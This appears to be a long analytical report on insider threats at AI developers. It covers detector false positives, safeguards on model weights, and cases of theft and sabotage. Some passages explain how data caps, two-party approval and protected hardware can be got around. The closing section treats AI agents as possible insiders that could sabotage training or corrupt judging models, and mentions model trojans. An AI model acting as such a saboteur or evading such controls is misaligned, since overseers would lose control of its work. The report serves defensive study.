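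Results also depended on whether a detector suited the attack. One designed to find the leader of a small group stealing company secrets put nine malicious user-days in its top 50 in September, but it ranked others no better than chance. Detectors based on web browsing did badly because the inserted insiders did little browsing. Senator and colleagues called the results encouraging but said the system was "not yet ready for deployment". *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, a follow-up by Young, Memory and colleagues, combined many detectors and found a wide variety of attacks over eight months without knowing in advance which to expect. This answers the concern that such systems find only what their designers had in mind, but it does not shorten the list that analysts must review.

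### Why scores on synthetic data do not carry over

Most researchers cannot access company records. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) found no comprehensive real-world dataset that was publicly available. Most recent studies used artificial data from CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The CERT datasets simulate logins, emails, file use, web visits and removable drive use at an invented company, and include a personality score for each employee.

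Harmful insiders are much too common in this data. The widely used version 4.2 has 70 among 1,000 users over 500 days, according to *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021). That is 7%, seventy times the rate in the worked example. With a test that has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, 87% of the people flagged in such a population would be harmful insiders, compared with 8% at the developer with five insiders among 5,000 staff. A researcher could correct for this difference with the formula above.

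The innocent users are a harder problem, because even a correct formula gives the wrong answer if the false positive rate put into it is too low. CERT's designers generated ordinary activity by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this makes it far more predictable than the behavior of real staff. A detector can therefore easily recognize normal activity. Real companies also change their software and procedures often, which alters the logs. *Chimera* (2025), a project that simulates companies with language models, links unrealistic data to high false positive rates when detectors are used outside the laboratory.

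*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing methods average an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on Chimera's more varied data. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The drop suggests that near-perfect scores on CERT mostly reflect how easy CERT is. Chimera's data are also artificial, though, so 0.83 does not predict performance at a real company.

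### Language models as detectors

Language models can read emails, chat and logs together, much as a human investigator would, and OpenAI and Anthropic expect their investigators to use them. Published tests have so far used simulated companies, and in those tests the models had the same difficulty with false positives.

In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) gave two models 385 artificial log messages, four of which showed an insider attack. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o found all four in each of three runs. Sonnet also flagged 35 to 42 innocent messages and GPT-4o more than 160, so about 9% of Sonnet's flags and about 2% of GPT-4o's were correct. On a set with no attacks, Sonnet flagged 45 messages. At the ADAMS company, which produced about 5.5 million records a day, a 10% false positive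 rate would mean half a million false alarms daily. Gelman and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.994 and 0.960, but they describe using the correct answer for each message to calculate the underlying scores, so the AUCs deserve little weight.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. Flynt tested ten on 51 simulated days at a company where one insider was careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. All ten identified the disgruntled and malicious insiders. But a buyer who compared only the scores for final verdicts would miss large differences in false positives. Eight models had the same overall score, yet the share of innocent staff they flagged before any attack began ranged from 2.1% to 81.3%. The worst, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees.

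The 2.1% false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on one person out of 48. The true rate could be well below 1% or as high as about 11%. At 2.1%, a company of 5,000 would wrongly flag about 105 people each time it ran the test.

The malicious insider tricked a colleague, Chris, by phone and then logged in to his account. The eight models with the lower verdict score all treated the strange login as evidence against Chris. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him because the login came from a device he did not normally use, while he was working as usual on his own device. A language model that checks for an innocent explanation in this way, instead of counting another anomaly, could be a useful follow-up test. However, Flynt tested this on only one such victim.

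Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) also used CERT data in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*. One language model summarized each run of ten events as a list of risk indicators, and another assessed how those indicators changed over time. The F1 score was 11.4 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier language-model system. But all the test data came from the 99 malicious users, with 46% of the samples showing malicious activity and the rest showing the same people behaving normally. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not reflect the real base rate. Their method may well be an improvement, but a test without innocent users could not measure how often it would accuse them.

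### Warning signs in a person's life

Security teams also look for warning signs away from the computer. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) sets out the best-known account of these signs, the "critical path". It has four elements, and risk grows as they accumulate. First, a person brings predispositions to the job, such as a drinking problem or a history of breaking rules. Stress follows, for example from debt, bereavement or a bad review. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues. Finally, the organization responds badly, by ignoring the problem or dismissing the person in a humiliating way.

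Of 24 convicted American spies in a 2010 study, 20 had problems with alcohol. Other research from that year found that 92% of insiders had at least one negative experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government, and that 80% of offenders had already come to their organization's attention for worrying behavior.

All these percentages describe offenders, so they roughly measure the sensitivity of each sign but not its false positive rate, which would require a comparison group of ordinary staff in similar jobs. The negative events included poor reviews, stressful workplaces and quarrels with colleagues. If half of innocent staff had similar experiences, then at a developer with five harmful insiders among 5,000 staff, only about one in 540 people with this sign would be harmful.

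Shaw and Sellers partly answer this by saying that, although few people with any one of these traits ever harm their employer, very few employees show the whole pattern. That is plausible, but without counting how many ordinary staff show the pattern, nobody can know whether "very few" means one employee in 100 or one in 10,000, and the model's value depends on which it is.

Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis, which Shaw and Sellers count as worrying behavior. Such an episode looks like evidence once investigators know that someone was a spy, but nobody would have gone back to look for similar episodes among colleagues who never spied. Known cases also leave out everyone who was never caught.

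The critical path is more convincing as advice on how to treat people. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure information systems, and they argue that an abrupt or hostile dismissal can provoke an attack. A company can handle dismissals decently and help an employee with debts without predicting who will turn against it. This help does no harm if the employee was never a threat, while keeping a secret file on them might.

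### Whether monitoring pays anyway

Defenders of monitoring can accept all of this and still argue that monitoring also deters misconduct, speeds up investigations and uncovers careless mistakes.

The case for deterrence is plausible but mostly untested. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably discouraged some violations and prompted some admissions, because people believed the test worked. It also found surprisingly little research on what makes deterrence work. Monitoring software might deter more than an occasional polygraph because it runs all the time, or it might deter less because staff stop thinking about it. It cannot deter a careless employee, who isn't planning a violation, and it may do little to deter someone who is acting under threat or who expects to be caught and accepts it.

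Successful deterrence would also be hard to detect. If monitoring persuades two of the five harmful insiders to give up, the company is safer, but only 5% of the original test's alerts are now correct, down from 8%. The accuracy would be the same if there had only ever been three harmful insiders. To tell whether monitoring deterred anyone, a company would need to compare similar groups with and without it, and thefts are so rare that even a large company might wait many years for an answer.

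The case for faster investigation is stronger, because a known incident raises the base rate. Suppose someone leaks a document that eighty people opened. If the leaker is one of them, the base rate is one in 80 instead of one in 1,000, and a flag from the original test is right about 53% of the time. If only six people could open the document, a flag is right about 95% of the time. These figures assume the test works equally well on leakers, but they show why a test too weak for screening can still help an investigation.

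Investigators need access logs, but not software that scores everyone every day. A company could record who opens its most sensitive files and leave the records unread until something goes wrong, which would spare innocent staff much of the suspicion that constant scoring brings. But the investigation would then begin only after the harm. That may be acceptable for a leaked launch date, but much less so for stolen model weights, which a developer cannot recover.

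Monitoring works best against careless mistakes, because they are probably far more common than theft. If 250 of the 5,000 staff made a particular mistake in a year, a test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would be right about 83% of the people it flagged. Many mistakes are also easy to define. A program that scans code for passwords doesn't need to judge anyone's motives, and after a false alarm the employee only has to read a message before going back to work.

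But systems built to catch spies can miss these mistakes. In Flynt's simulation, the careless insider's only mistake was leaving a password or similar credential in a description of code changes. The main detector required two separate warning signs before flagging anyone, a sensible rule for limiting false alarms, so it could never have flagged him. Flynt had to add a separate scanner for single serious errors. A developer could run that scanner without building profiles of its staff, so catching carelessness does little to justify the more intrusive monitoring meant to find thieves.

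## Theft of model weights and research secrets

Monitoring misses many of the rare insiders who steal, so AI developers also try to make theft difficult for people they have no reason to suspect. Their defenses are meant to stop exfiltration, which is moving protected data out of an organization without permission, whether over a network, on a drive or on paper. These defenses protect model weights far better than research secrets.

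### Why weights are easier to guard

The main difference is size. A model with P parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at b bytes each, fills P × b bytes. A byte is eight bits, so over a link that carries r bits a second, copying the model takes

time in seconds = (8 × P × b) / r

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it over a link capped at one megabit per second would take about 93 days. A page describing a key training method has perhaps 3,000 characters and would take about a fortieth of a second to copy over the same link.

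Researchers can use a model without reading its weights, so a company can deny most of them access to the file and lose little. Research secrets are harder to restrict because researchers have to read, discuss and change them to do their jobs. A method may be in code, chat threads and meeting slides, and in the memory of everyone who attended the meeting. When an engineer leaves, the company can cut off access to the records, but the engineer may still remember the method.

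Whether losing model weights or research secrets is worse depends on the thief. A criminal group with a modest number of chips could run stolen weights at once but could do little with a training method. A rival with plenty of chips and skilled staff might prefer the method, because it could improve every model the rival trains afterward, whereas stolen weights lose value when the next model comes out. Stolen weights may also expose the thief, since the developer might recognize its model from the answers, while a stolen method leaves few traces outside the rival's offices.

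### Caps on outgoing data

A data cap limits how much data can leave a network in a given time. Engineers put the machines that hold the weights on a separate network with few exits, and equipment at each exit counts the outgoing data and slows or blocks anything over the limit.

The cap gives the security team time. An analyst who reviews the traffic once a week has 13 chances over 93 days to notice a steady, unexplained flow. If each review had only a 20% chance of catching it and the reviews were independent, the analyst would catch it about 95% of the time. The reviews probably wouldn't be independent, because an analyst who takes the flow for normal traffic one week is likely to do so again the next.

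A developer has to set the cap high enough to let the model's answers out. Suppose a service writes 100 words a day for each of a billion users. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, or about 56 megabits a second. A single cap high enough for this traffic would let a terabyte through in 40 hours. The developer could spread the service over many clusters of machines, each with its own low cap, but it would then have to guard a copy of the weights in every cluster. It could also send answers through a separate exit that passes only short pieces of text.

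Exceptions are another weakness. Staff have to move weights from the training cluster to the clusters that will serve the model, so someone must be able to lift the cap, and an insider with that authority could lift it to steal the weights. The file can also be smaller than the example assumes. Engineers often store each parameter in half a byte to make a model cheaper to run, which reduces its quality somewhat and would cut the 93 days to about 46.

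A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. To prevent this kind of theft, companies control who can enter the data center and encrypt stored weights, so that a stolen drive is useless without a key kept elsewhere.

### Two-party control

Two-party control requires a second authorized person to approve a sensitive action. Suppose an engineer needs to copy a model's weights to another cluster. She files a request that states what she will copy, where and why. A colleague who knows the project reads the request and approves it from a separate account. The system releases the decryption key only after both people have signed, and it records their names.

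Collusion between a harmful insider and their reviewer is usually a small risk. If a developer has five harmful insiders among 5,000 staff, a colleague chosen at random to review one of them has about a one in 1,250 chance of being another. The chance is much higher if the insider can choose the reviewer, or if the same recruiter has approached both of them.

Reviewers' inattention matters more. A reviewer who has approved thirty legitimate requests a day for two years has probably stopped reading them. Even if reviewers notice only one improper request in five, the review requirement may deter some thieves, because they know a colleague will see the request and that their name will stay on it.

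One person can also supply both approvals by taking over a second account, as the malicious insider in Flynt's simulation did with his colleague Chris's. Physical security keys make this harder, since the thief also needs an object the colleague carries. The administrators who maintain the approval software could switch it off, so changes to that software need a second approval as well.

Two-party control is practical for weights because people rarely need to copy them, but no company could require a second person's approval every time a researcher opens a code file.

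### Fewer people and fewer copies

In a 2024 study, RAND urged developers to gather all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people authorized to access them. A smaller group is less likely to include a harmful insider. If each employee independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being one, a group of 500 with access has a 39% chance of containing at least one, compared with 2.5% for a group of 25.

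A smaller group is a more obvious target, because a recruiter who learns the 25 names knows whom to approach. But even if targeting made each member five times as likely to be harmful, the group's chance of containing a harmful insider would be about 12%, still well below the larger group's 39%.

The hard part is counting everyone who has access to the weights. A company may list 25 people who can read them and overlook the administrators who can grant themselves permission, the cloud company's technicians, and the AI agents that run with an engineer's credentials. Ruth's forgotten permission would have kept her in the group for months without anyone intending it.

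The best-known leaks of model weights happened after developers had shared copies with outsiders. The weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral leaked, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. No data cap or approval rule inside Meta or Mistral would have stopped either leak, because the copies were already on other people's machines.

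### Protected hardware

A developer can encrypt weights on disk and while sending them over a network, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator of the machine may then be able to read them from memory. To address this, RAND recommended confidential computing, in which the chip sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read. A separate server releases the decryption key only after checking a signed report from the chip, called an attestation, which shows that the chip is genuine and is running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights only inside the protected area.

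The administrator can no longer read the weights, but whoever approves the software gains a similar power. If the approved software includes a debugging tool that prints out weights, the attestation will still be valid, so software approval is a good candidate for two-party control. Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws in protected chips. Exploiting some of them requires physical access to the machine, which data center staff can get more easily than a foreign hacker can. A large model runs across many chips at once, so engineers also have to protect the connections between them.

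Protected hardware doesn't stop distillation either, since anyone allowed to use the model can still collect its answers. RAND also recommended hardening the software through which people use a model and paying outside experts to attack the defenses.

### What is left for research secrets

Developers have weaker tools for protecting research methods than for protecting weights. Besides using compartments, a company can split a secret so that the team that prepares the training data doesn't know how another team schedules the training. An engineer who leaves takes only part of the method. But someone has to combine the parts, usually the most senior researchers, whom rivals most want to hire.

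The law only partly protects research secrets when employees leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids departing engineers from taking confidential methods but lets them use their general skill and experience, and the two are hard to separate. An engineer who knows that a promising idea failed after two months of expensive experiments can save a new employer those months by steering a meeting toward something else, and the old company's monitoring software would not record it.

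Delaying the spread of research secrets may be more realistic than keeping them permanently, because rivals often find the same method independently. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year after they left. After a year, much of what they knew may have been out of date. Such restrictions are expensive for the company and hard on the researchers, but unlike a cap on outgoing data, they also cover what researchers remember.

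### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved secrets rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google, moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence described in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

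Spread over a year, 2,000 pages is five or six a day. As plain text, they would be about six megabytes, which the link that takes 93 days to send a terabyte would send in under a minute. Google was already using Facade, but Facade is not meant to catch people who misuse files from their own work, and Ding's job was to develop software for the kind of machines described in the files.

The March 2024 indictment describes how Google discovered the theft. In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. VOA Chinese reports that he had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks earlier. A few days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented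 himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his past network activity and found that he had been copying files for a year. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China.

Google's monitoring raised an alert about Ding, though nineteen months late, and the weakness was in the follow-up. The investigator accepted an explanation that would be true of most employees who trigger such an alert. Searching Ding's old uploads at that point would have separated him from the innocent majority, and it would barely have inconvenienced an honest employee. Google already had the records, which it found when it ran that search three weeks later.

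A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict on August 20. He acquitted Ding of the espionage charges but upheld the convictions for trade secret theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft and did not prove that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Each count of trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison.

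That judgment helps Ding, but it also raises concern about Google's monitoring, which missed a disorganized thief for more than a year and a half. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company, the investment firm MiraclePlus, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. The sanctions law covers significant theft of trade secrets, so it did not require an espionage conviction. Ding is appealing what remains of the verdict, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

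### Xuechen Li, xAI and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of poaching staff to get xAI's secrets.

A judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in June 2026, saying xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge did not allow another attempt because xAI still had no plausible claim that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

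This ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and left open whether Li took anything. It also shows why a company can't count on the courts to undo the loss of a research secret. A developer may have logs of what an employee copied before leaving, but the rival would hold any evidence of how it used the material. xAI had to plausibly allege that OpenAI had used its secrets before it could demand OpenAI's internal records. That rule protects companies from rivals who would sue just to read their files. OpenAI may well have done nothing wrong, but the same rule could also protect a company that had used stolen methods and been careful about it.

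### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty. Staff found the device around September 30, 2026, plugged into the back of a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments.

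It is possible that nobody obtained any secrets. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files, so it is unknown whether the device captured a conversation (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). OpenAI has also said it found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The single charge, which carries up to five years in prison, covers trying to intercept speech as well as succeeding, so the unreadable files do not necessarily defeat it.

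Investigators gathered most of the evidence against Alfozan after the device was discovered, when they were looking for whoever had planted it. Older camera footage showed him near the room on ten days in September. A camera installed after the discovery allegedly filmed him checking behind the television on October 5, and that day security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room. He was arrested on October 9. He did not have permission to attend meetings in the room, so if the allegation is true, OpenAI's controls on the room failed to keep him out.

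Some of the alleged warning signs were in OpenAI's own records. Gioino reports that about six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. These questions look suspicious alongside a hidden microphone, but anyone booking a meeting might ask them, so a rule that flagged them would mostly flag people doing that. Fortune asked OpenAI whether the prompts had alerted it before the discovery, but had received no reply by publication.

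Prosecutors have also suggested a foreign connection, though they have not charged Alfozan with espionage. They allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*), and that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Alfozan's lawyer called the accusations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

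The espionage theory had weakened by late November. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had kept Alfozan in jail in October as a flight risk but agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that this wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The trial is set for January 20, 2027.

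Whatever the verdict, the case shows that defenses for weights do little against eavesdropping. A recorder in a meeting room doesn't touch the company's network, so data caps and access logs don't apply. Developers need older methods, such as regular searches of sensitive rooms, locks that open only for named people, and covers on unused ports.

### What the known cases can show

None of these three people is known to have taken model weights. *The International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The best-known breaches of 2026 don't change that. Alfozan's charge concerns a recorder, and the group that used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview was able to use the model but did not get a copy of it. The report's finding is compatible with the escapes of LLaMA and the Mistral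 model if those count as leaks by legitimate recipients rather than thefts, though the distinction may matter little to a developer that has lost control of its weights.

The absence of confirmed thefts of model weights could mean that the defenses work, that thieves prefer research secrets because they are easier to take, or that someone has stolen weights unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that had obtained a leading model would have strong reason to run it secretly on its own machines.

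Known cases are a poor guide to how thefts usually happen. Ding drew attention to himself by uploading files from China and speaking at an investor event, and someone who did neither might not have been caught. Companies can also avoid embarrassment by settling a case privately, so that it never becomes public. Both criminal cases involve foreign nationals, but US prosecutors look hardest where they suspect a foreign state, so two cases are almost no evidence of whether foreign staff are riskier. The courts have so far not found proof in either case that the defendant worked for a foreign government.

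The total number of thefts is roughly the number of known thefts divided by the share that companies catch. Analysts using Facade would have caught about a quarter of the simulated attackers at Google. At that rate, there would be about three undetected thefts for every known one. If companies caught only 5%, there would be about nineteen. Nobody has measured this share for real thieves at an AI developer.

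A developer could at least measure how many simulated thefts its security team notices by asking a few trusted employees to try to take harmless marked files, some as large as a set of weights and some as small as a page of notes. Unlike the volunteers in Google's exercise, these employees should take files from their own projects, as Ding did, and have a year to do it.

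## Sabotage by staff and by AI agents

An insider can damage a company's work without stealing anything, so defenses meant to slow theft, such as caps on outgoing data, don't help against sabotage.

### What counts as sabotage

Intent separates sabotage from error and negligence. An engineer may lose a training dataset by typing the wrong folder name or by skipping a required backup. If she deletes it to make a project fail, she commits sabotage, even if she believes the project is dangerous. She could instead protest openly by refusing the assignment and telling her manager why.

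Sabotage can be hard to distinguish from error even after a trial. In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang logged in without permission to servers that the company had retired and mistakenly deleted 89 terabytes of training data, according to DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. A mistaken deletion would not be sabotage, but DoNews generated its brief automatically, and the long prison term suggests that the court may have found more intent than the brief conveys.

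### A model that underperforms

Suppose Ruth Pell, the fictional engineer, changes how her company's training code selects data, and the next model scores 64 on a coding test instead of the expected 70. Her code may contain a bug, her idea may have been bad, or she may have lowered the score on purpose. Disappointing training runs are routine, so her colleagues will look for a bug or a bad idea and probably won't think of sabotage.

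When a model scores lower than expected after training, engineers start by repeating the run with the same code and data on other machines. If the score recovers, the cause was probably faulty hardware or chance variation between runs. If it stays low, they go back to the last version that worked and search the changes made since. With 64 changes to check, they can undo half, train again to see which half contains the fault, and keep halving. Finding a single bad change this way takes six runs, or 18 days at three days a run. The method is unreliable if the fault appears only now and then.

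Suppose the search leads to Ruth's change. If the code does what she proposed, her idea was probably bad, though she could have proposed a bad idea deliberately. If the code does something else, she either made a mistake or meant to do damage, and reading the code may not show which. The team can repair the model without knowing whether she acted deliberately, but the company can't decide whether to keep her until it knows.

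Sabotage remains an unlikely explanation even when a change looks suspicious. Suppose a company traces 121 poor runs to faulty code in a year, and one of them was sabotage. Suppose the written description of a change fails to match the code in half of sabotage cases but in only 5% of honest mistakes. About one in 13 of the faulty changes with mismatched descriptions would then be sabotage. A second incident involving the same person would be much stronger evidence.

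Small losses are even harder to trace. If the scores of identical runs typically differ from their average by about a point, the team would need roughly 16 runs with Ruth's change and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss. Researchers can do that with small experimental models, but developers don't train a leading model 32 times to check one engineer's work.

Finding a flaw that looks planted in a model doesn't prove sabotage, because the flaw may have arisen by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The program studied trojans, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The researchers found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts such as associating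 cows with grass.

Reviewers may also miss deliberate damage. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites work by Gan et al. and Ye et al. as evidence that people seem bad at detecting research sabotage, even with a language model's help. Anthropic researchers found in 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

Undetected damage to one model could spread to later ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use their models to produce training data for later models and to judge the results. Someone who corrupted the judging model could affect every model it assesses.

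### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage at an AI developer concerns Tian Keyu, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company dismissed him in August 2024. In October it confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance, Tian and his former colleagues have since given three incompatible accounts of what he did.

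Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports that ByteDance told its staff Tian had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training runs, because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. TechNode (2024) reported that the company said the interference did not affect its official projects or other business. The company also called online rumors of an attack on 8,000 chips, with losses of more than $10 million, seriously exaggerated.

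Tian said on a podcast in October 2026 that another intern had taken computing power from colleagues and stopped their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. So he had OpenAI's GPT write a program to halt or freeze that intern's jobs, and he used it about five times in ten days, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). He admits he was wrong but rejects the charge of "poisoning" models. Even on this account, he deliberately disrupted a colleague's research, which is sabotage on a small scale. The dispute is over how long it lasted, how he did it and whom it hurt.

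Huxiu reports that former colleagues published a long rebuttal less than 13 hours after the podcast appeared, and that five of them backed it under their own names. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024. They say it began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 chips, and moved to Goku, a much larger video project. The damage allegedly looked like random faults, so the teams blamed hardware, storage or their own settings. From May to July, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took shifts around the clock to find the cause. The colleagues say Tian sat in on the daily troubleshooting meetings, where he could hear what they planned to check next.

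On July 30, while examining a machine that kept failing, a team member happened to notice that someone had altered a standard software library installed on it. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had logged in. Huxiu reports that when a manager asked Tian why, he said he had logged in to study the code. The next day the team found files in his personal directory that they believe explain the earlier faults.

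The login record is good evidence that Tian used the machine, but it can't show what happened in March. The colleagues' evidence for March is the files and a later search of old code changes. This may be strong evidence, but no court is known to have accepted their full timeline. iFeng confirmed the backgrounds of some of the signatories, but that doesn't confirm their technical claims. People who learn that a colleague interfered with their work may also start blaming him for ordinary failures. But ByteDance's dates, though they cover a shorter period than the colleagues' dates, don't fit Tian's figure of ten days either. Tian had not responded to the new allegations by mid-October.

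ByteDance sued Tian in November 2024 for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Lawsuits between companies and employees are common in China, but Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern, and for so much, is unusual. The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. According to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg read a ruling in the case and reported that he also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan covers his three years' wages and some of the company's legal costs, so the wages may not be an additional penalty. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

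The judgment doesn't settle which account is right, because a court can find a breach of contract without deciding whether the interference lasted ten days or five months. The outcome is also unlikely to deter others. A paper with Tian as its first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024, and investors had put nearly $30 million into his startup by October 2026.

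### Defenses against sabotage

The most familiar defense is code review, in which a second engineer reads each change before it joins the shared code and the system records both names. Reviewers mostly catch honest mistakes, but a saboteur has to get past them too. Review would probably have missed the alteration ByteDance's team found, because it was in software installed on one machine and not in the project's own code.

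A file check can cover that gap. Software computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file's contents, and compares it with the hash of the official version. Almost any alteration produces a different hash, so a check before each run would detect edits to the library. The company has to keep the list of correct hashes where the people who use the machines can't change it.

Developers can also record where each dataset and code change came from, who added it and which training runs used it. If a dataset turns out to be harmful, the team can find every model trained on it. Reese and colleagues recommend such checks as one layer among several, since no organization can fully vet the public data and outside models it builds on. They also say that inspecting the finished model is a poor substitute, because statistical tests of a model's weights worked best on small models and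 nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan completely without harming normal performance. A developer with good records can at least go back to a version that predates the bad data.

Repeating a training run is more informative when a different person starts it from clean copies. At ByteDance, the researcher leading LlamaGen spent weeks adjusting settings and checking storage. According to Huxiu, his training recovered only after he deleted his local files, downloaded the originals again and restricted who could change them. This fixed the problem but didn't reveal the cause, and the colleagues found the suspicious code change only months later.

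Separation of duties divides work so that no one person can both do damage and hide it. For example, the engineers who write the training code don't run the tests used to evaluate the model, and neither group can edit the logs. Two-party control applies the same idea to a single action. If the colleagues' account is right, ByteDance's team also needed separation of duties in its investigation, because the man they later accused was helping to look for the fault. A developer that suspects sabotage can assign the investigation to a few people outside the project, though they will know the code less well than the project's engineers.

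All of these defenses take time, but they also catch bugs, so a company benefits from them even if it never employs a saboteur. Because they examine work rather than people, an engineer whose change fails a check doesn't have to explain her debts or late hours.

### Whether an AI agent is an insider

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing code or starting training runs. It needs credentials to do this, and it acts with authority that an employee or the company has delegated to it. That access makes it an insider under the broader definition. Martin and Mercer argue that their narrower definition, based on betrayed trust, works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

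Intent is hard to define for an AI agent. Martin and Mercer suggest that it could mean what the agent's developers designed it to do, what its instructions require, or behavior that emerges without anyone having planned it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, avoids the problem by reducing insider risk to authorized access and a harmful action, whether or not the insider meant any harm. US government definitions already cover unwitting harm by people, so an agent that leaks a file by mistake fits them about as well as a careless employee does.

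The memo is about government agencies and contractors, but an agent that edits a developer's training code also has authorized access and can do harm. Pistillo and colleagues warn that existing programs may not cover AI at all, because many US rules define an insider as a "person" or "personnel". By contrast, Delaney and colleagues note that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats, including sabotage "carried out by models".

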